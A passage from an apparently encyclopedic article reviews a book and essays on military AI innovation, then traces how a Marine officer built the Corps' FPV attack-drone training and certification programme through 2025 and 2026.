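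Engineers can calculate Shannon's channel capacity, but the book's version has no unit, so a historian has to judge how open an organisation was. The historian usually knows whether the organisation succeeded, which makes it easy to find openness in the successful ones.

Jensen and colleagues apply the theory to four cases:

- radar, from 1902 to 1941
- SAGE, the first computerised air defence network, from 1948 to 1956
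- the "revolution in military affairs", from 1980 to 2000, when American officers debated how precision weapons and computers would change war
- armed drones, chiefly the Predator, from 1993 to 2001.

British radar is the clearest success. In the early 1930s many British leaders believed that no defence could stop a bomber fleet, so Britain's only protection was bombers of its own. Stanley Baldwin summed up this belief in 1932 when he said "the bomber will always get through". Some proposed alternatives, including a "death ray", were fantasies. But a small group of officers and scientists, among them Henry Tizard and Robert Watson-Watt, shared a different idea of how air defence could work, and British institutions were flexible enough to let them pursue it. Politicians supported them, eventually including Baldwin.

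The result was Chain Home, a network of radar stations connected to the air defence system. Radar became useful because its warnings of approaching raids reached people who could send fighters to meet them. France also had radar pioneers, including Pierre David, but its leaders failed to settle on one line of development or connect it to a plan for fighting, and experts left for private companies.

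The comparison supports the theory, since both countries had the technology but only Britain built the network. It doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that Britain had stronger reasons to put air defence first. Britain was an island whose survival depended on stopping bombers, while France had to prepare for a land invasion.

Venable, writing in Strategic Studies Quarterly, found the radar chapter persuasive on the whole but thought the other cases weaker. Radar takes up 43 pages and SAGE about 12. She found no convincing evidence for the authors' claim that the US Air Force was open to SAGE because the service was new. About 40 per cent of the sources in the Predator chapter come from a single book. She also wanted a clearer account of resonance, and doubted that the chapter on the revolution in military affairs belonged with the rest, since the authors call the change evolutionary.

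She objects most seriously to the book's conclusion that AI will do best where varied groups of soldiers and civilians can experiment and challenge accepted ideas, because hardly anyone would disagree. The book would be more useful if it explained how much openness is enough, or what an armed force should give up to get it. Experiments cost money, and a force that questions everything may never settle on one system, which was part of the French problem.

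### Four versions of 2040

The book closes with four imagined futures, which the authors adapted for *War on the Rocks* in 2023. Each follows the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking American officer, on the way to work in 2040. The futures differ according to the two conditions in the theory.

| Future | Bureaucracy | Ideas about war | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
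| Fragmented development | Resists change | New ideas in circulation | US Army in the 1990s |
| Wild goose chases | Allows new units and experiments | Old | French radar between the wars |
| Stagnation | Resists change | Old | Failed "death rays" and early drones |
| Promise fulfilled | Open | Open to challenge | British radar before 1940 |

In the July essay, *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare*, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023) imagine officers whose organisation blocks their good ideas. In their scenario, the Army still sends a division headquarters to run a mission in Africa that the chairman once did with a few intelligence officers and special operators. They draw a parallel with General Gordon Sullivan, who tried to prepare the Army for the information age in the 1990s but saw change come only a generation later.

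*The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (August 2023) describes a future of wild goose chases, in which the services have money and experimental units but use them to perfect the battles they already wanted to fight. In this scenario, a Marine general buys the best decision software available and applies it to squad attacks. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo think this future is less likely than the one in which bureaucracy blocks new ideas, though they give no probabilities.

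Both obstacles appear in the stagnation essay, *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part III* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023), where the chairman is an old marine who distrusts the machines. The essay also gives him some good reasons. As a young officer, he saw a lance corporal hide his face behind a tortoise shell and creep up on an automated sentry, which mistook him for an endangered species and signalled all the other sentries to stand down. He also complains of scarce battlefield bandwidth and legal limits on sharing data. Cuomo had encountered the bandwidth problem in the Osprey exercises. More open-minded generals would not remove it, and the theory is little help with technology that isn't ready.

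The essays also continue the dispute over Force Design 2030. In one, retired officers who see themselves as Spartans have defeated the reforms. In another, the traditionalists' heroes include Charles Krulak, who criticized the plan in real life. The fiction portrays these opponents as vain or nostalgic instead of answering their arguments. The commentary on wild goose chases is fairer and says that neither side is right about everything.

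*The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part IV* (Cuomo, Jensen and Whyte, 2023) describes a future in which military reforms succeed. Leaders start from a strategic need, in this case stopping Russian interference in Europe, and connect inventive people across the services. In the story, by 2035 facial recognition exposes Russia's covert soldiers and drone swarms watch its militias. But Russia has also lost in Ukraine, its currency has collapsed, and better energy efficiency has weakened its hold over Europe. Because these events also help NATO, the story can't show how much the reforms achieved.

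The signs the authors offer for telling real change from superficial change are more useful. They would look for entirely new units and command arrangements, and for new versions of the Army's and Marine Corps' basic manuals on fighting. They would not count new software in old organisations as real change.

### Replicator

In the last essay, published in November 2023, the authors were encouraged by Replicator, a Pentagon programme to offset China's advantage in numbers by fielding many drones and other systems cheap enough to lose. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks wanted them fielded within 18 to 24 months, years faster than normal purchasing would allow. The authors saw early proof of progress in a Marine Corps project for low-cost autonomous aircraft. Cuomo was working in the Pentagon at the time, but the authors state that the views are their own.

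Even if Replicator had delivered everything on time, it would have met only part of the authors' standard. It was mainly a way to buy equipment quickly, and their July essay had warned about that, citing armies between the world wars that gave tanks to infantry platoons instead of building armoured formations.

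## Building the Marine Corps' attack drone training

Cuomo left the Pentagon in 2024 to command Weapons Training Battalion at Quantico. *Weapons Training Battalion Change of Command ceremony* (Brandes, 2024) dates the ceremony to 26 July and describes the battalion as the Corps' centre for small-arms marksmanship, including doctrine, training, competitions and equipment.

Cuomo recalled in *Every Marine a Drone Operator* (2025) that at a holiday party with senior officials that December, someone told him the Corps was "way behind" on everything to do with drones and asked whether he would run a drone team similar to the battalion's shooting team. The immediate concern was the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small drone that a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. Both sides in the war in Ukraine were using armed FPV drones.

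Two generals created the Marine Corps Attack Drone Team on 3 January 2025, as Barker reports in *Marine Corps Launches Attack Drone Team* (2025). They were Anthony Henderson, head of Training Command, and Simon Doran, head of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which tests new equipment and ideas. Cuomo helped plan the team, which was under his command, but Major Alejandro Tavizon and later Major Miguel Ramirez ran it day to day.

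### Why a marksmanship unit

Cuomo explained the choice by comparing it to how the Corps had improved its rifle shooting. In 1899, he said, the commandant thought the Corps shot badly, and only 80 of its roughly 6,000 marines had any marksmanship qualification. In 1901 the commandant created the Marine Corps Shooting Team. It gathered the best shots in one place, and they taught everyone else, until "every Marine a rifleman" became how the Corps saw itself. Cuomo wanted the drone team to do the same by first building expertise and then spreading it, which he called much harder.

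He also told Schogol (2025), in *Marine Corps stands up 'attack drone team' to take lessons from Ukraine*, that the Shooting Team had more recently helped the Corps adopt its current infantry rifle, the M27. So the battalion already knew how to develop lessons and tests for a new weapon and train instructors to teach it.

The story from 1901 shows how low the Corps started, but not how long the improvement took or how much the team contributed to it. Rifles also change slowly, so a shooting instructor can teach much the same lesson for years. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, told DefenseScoop (*Marine Corps wants 10,000 new drones this year*) that Ukrainians say they alter their drone designs every couple of weeks as the Russians find countermeasures. At that pace, a drone instructor may have to relearn the subject between classes. Cuomo expected this and said the drone team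 would keep adding to its manual as drones changed.

### Learning to fly, then writing it down

The team had nine members in April 2025 and 12 by summer. All were volunteers, some from the battalion and some with a background in intelligence. They began with radio-controlled drones in February, and worked out what a pilot must be able to do, under what conditions and to what standard.

An early trial encouraged the team. A lance corporal became a "basically trained" pilot after 26 hours on a simulator, Cuomo said in Marine Corps Times' *Marine training chief wants to let NCOs loose with more drone access* (2025). The trial involved only one volunteer, and the team had so far flown only with simulated payloads. Cuomo nevertheless thought the Corps could adapt existing courses instead of building one that lasted months, and he wanted to "let NCOs loose" by leaving much of the work to sergeants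 and corporals. He had relied on junior leaders in the same way in Helmand.

Permission to fly was a bigger obstacle than skill. In spring 2025 a unit could wait a month or more for clearance to fly a small drone on its own base, and one or two months for approval to use the radio frequencies needed for formal training on a range. Cuomo wanted clearance to take 15 to 20 minutes, so that infantry could practise near their barracks with unarmed drones as easily as they drilled with unloaded rifles. He expected new rules within months. But that December Lieutenant Colonel John Dick, a reconnaissance battalion commander, told Roaten for *US Marine Corps to field thousands of FPVs in 2026* that federal limits on frequencies still made ranges hard to book.

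The Corps published a 90-page handbook on using the drones in August 2025. In September the team competed alongside Army Rangers and Navy SEALs at a US National Drone Association contest in Florida. The three units attacked in turn in a joint strike, and the team won an award for its contribution. Nix (2025), in *MCADT receives Commander’s Intent for Drone Dominance Award*, does not report how the team placed against the others.

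### Competitions that end in a certificate

The team had only 12 members, too few to teach the whole infantry, so it had to train other instructors. It added drone events to the Corps' annual marksmanship competitions that were both courses and contests. Units sent the marines they wanted as their experts. The team taught and tested them, certified those who passed, and sent them back to their units to train others. About 20 marines attended the first event, at Quantico in November 2025. They came from a reserve reconnaissance battalion and from The Basic School, where new officers train. Their next task was to help teach hundreds of lieutenants and reservists.

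The second event was in Okinawa from 3 to 12 December. *Marine Corps launches new drone training program* (Nix, 2025) reports that the two events certified 19 drone operators, 5 instructors, 7 payload specialists (who prepare the munitions) and 2 payload specialist instructors. More events were scheduled in Hawaii, California and North Carolina, followed by a championship at Quantico in April 2026 to select marines to join the team for later contests. Cuomo spoke at the Hawaii competition in March, which also certified instructors.

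Between the first two competitions, Cuomo and the team went to Puerto Rico to train part of the 22nd Marine Expeditionary Unit, with which he had once deployed. The unit was in the Caribbean during the American military build-up against Venezuela. Training took about six weeks and consisted of classes, 30 hours on simulators, flying and, at the end, live fire. Cuomo told DefenseScoop that 14 operators and 11 payload specialists qualified and two marines needed more training (*In a sign of more to come, the Corps certified forward-deployed Marines*). Those who qualified were the first marines to earn the certificates while deployed. When DefenseScoop reported on the training, the unit had not used the drones on an operation.

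Cuomo said the training had extended the marines' reach from about 1,000 metres to 20 kilometres. Dick said live-fire flights elsewhere in the Corps had covered 2 to 8 kilometres, and that operators had reached 20 kilometres only with a training round. Units were losing between 10 and 25 per cent of their drones in training, and pilots often lost contact with them because of weak connections.

In December 2025 the Corps turned the method into a training system with six trial courses, eight certifications and seven regional hubs. The hubs included schools, two infantry divisions, the main Marine force in the Pacific and the Corps' special operations command. Weapons Training Battalion became the interim central hub, in charge of standards, certification and safety. Marines with suitable experience could get a certificate without repeating the training.

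The marines earned their certificates by meeting a standard the team had largely written, taught and tested itself, but the certificates don't show how they would cope with an enemy who was jamming them or hunting for the pilot. The course lengths have critics too. Jake Steckler, a former Army helicopter pilot who observed drone operations in Ukraine, noted that Ukraine has more than 30 schools and centres for drone operators, and that the head of one called it "impossible" to teach certain skills in as little as a month. Seck (2026), who quotes Steckler in *The Dawn of the Drone Wars*, says the American services' basic courses last at least a week. This criticism applies less to the six weeks in Puerto Rico than to the 26-hour trial. A short course may still be enough for a first group of instructors if they keep flying afterwards.

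### The May 2026 goal

When the Corps announced the hubs, it promised to certify hundreds more marines within months. It said all infantry battalions, reconnaissance battalions and littoral combat teams (the littoral regiments' infantry) would be equipped to use FPV attack drones by May 2026.

The infantry battalions got their drones on time. Colonel Jeremie Hester, head of the Corps' drone task force, told Seck that each had received 80 to 90 by the end of May. He did not mention the reconnaissance battalions or the littoral combat teams, so the public record confirms only part of the goal. The Corps probably had enough drones for the rest. At 80 to 90 each, the 21 infantry battalions in Berger's plan would need fewer than 1,900, and Cuomo put the total at more than 3,500 on 30 April.

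Training is harder to judge because neither Hester nor Cuomo said how many marines held certificates by then. In his statement to Congress on 12 May, the commandant, Smith, credited the team's "aggressive training and experimentation", but said the Corps was still working towards full implementation and to add FPV drones to entry-level courses. Battalions therefore had the equipment before the Corps had finished developing the training. Replicator had carried a similar risk, though this time training had begun before most of the drones arrived.

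### "Zero" drones in October

Cuomo gave the total of 3,500 at a trade show in Washington, where he asked the audience to think back to October 2025. "We had zero FPV attack drones in the United States," he said, as Marine Corps Times reported.

That is not literally true. Cuomo's team flew an FPV drone, the Neros Archer, on a range at Quantico on 7 March 2025, and he spoke to reporters about its price and flight range after a demonstration that month. Roaten reports that the Corps had been testing the Archer since at least 2024. The September contest in Florida also took place before October.

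He most likely meant that ordinary combat units had none. The Corps had arranged a one-time purchase of 3,200 Archers and planned to start issuing them in November, but a government shutdown slowed deliveries. The introduction to *How a Team of Marines Built the Corps' FPV Drone Training Program* (Cuomo, Pearsoll and colleagues, 2026), a *War on the Rocks* podcast with Cuomo and five of his marines, says the Corps had "virtually no" such drones the previous autumn, which fits the evidence better.

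The jump to 3,500 came mostly from purchases. Cuomo credited clear orders from the top and the marines' adaptability. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the services to acquire cheap drones faster, and a member of the team handed him the memorandum with that order to sign. The training figures are far smaller, but they are a better measure of what the battalion achieved.

### Who chooses the target

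Marine Corps Times misleadingly called the new drones an "autonomous weapons stockpile". A person steers an ordinary FPV drone all the way to the target and can turn it away at any point while the link holds.

In July 2025, however, Cuomo described a more automated version to reporters. According to Defense One's *How the Marines’ attack drone team is defining UAV warfare*, a drone with added software that Ukrainian forces were using could lock onto a target much as the Javelin anti-tank missile does. A Javelin gunner picks the target, and the missile then guides itself. If the drone software works the same way, a person still decides what to attack, but the drone flies the last stretch itself. This is a much smaller step toward automation than the one in "Marine Warbot Companies". The article does not say whether an operator could call off the attack after locking on.

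In July the team added drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which it was learning to use as another answer to jamming. Radio jammers are thought unable to block the cable's signal. Unlike the warbot plan's switch to full autonomy, a cable lets the pilot stay in control unless it breaks.

Cuomo's reported remarks from 2025 and 2026 concentrate on training, range and cost. They do not address how much autonomy weapons should have, which he had written about in 2018. The Corps was still interested in the technology, and in December 2025 it asked manufacturers about autonomy and machine learning as part of a plan to buy 10,000 more small drones.

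### The handover

Cuomo had left the battalion by 1 July 2026, when *War on the Rocks* released the podcast and noted that he had changed command since the recording. Colonel Charles Anklam III succeeded him. On 2 July, in *Establishment of the Marine Corps Robotics Integration Group (MCRIG)* (2026), the Corps announced the new group, based at Twentynine Palms in California. The group took over standardising training in using small drones and defending against them. This change began before Cuomo left, when a decision memorandum of 30 March set up a training hub for small drones under the command at Twentynine Palms. The battalion's central role in this training had always been temporary.

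The Attack Drone Team stayed at Quantico and returned to the first half of its original mission, testing new drones and drafting the initial tactics and training. The Robotics Integration Group turns those drafts into standard courses and sets the qualifications for instructors. The regional hubs teach the courses and report what they learn. A new Counter Drone Team in the same battalion does the equivalent work on defence, as Infante explains in *TECOM establishes Marine Corps Robotics Integration Group and Counter Drone Team* (2026).

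Under Cuomo, the people who tested the drones also wrote the lessons and certified the students. Splitting the work gives the Corps a check on the team's standards and enough staff to run a permanent programme. It also adds a step between discovering that a tactic no longer works and changing the course, which could matter when drone designs change within weeks. In July the group was still advertising for staff to move to California during fiscal year 2027.

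The podcast page says only that Cuomo was "off to his next assignment". No published source names the post.
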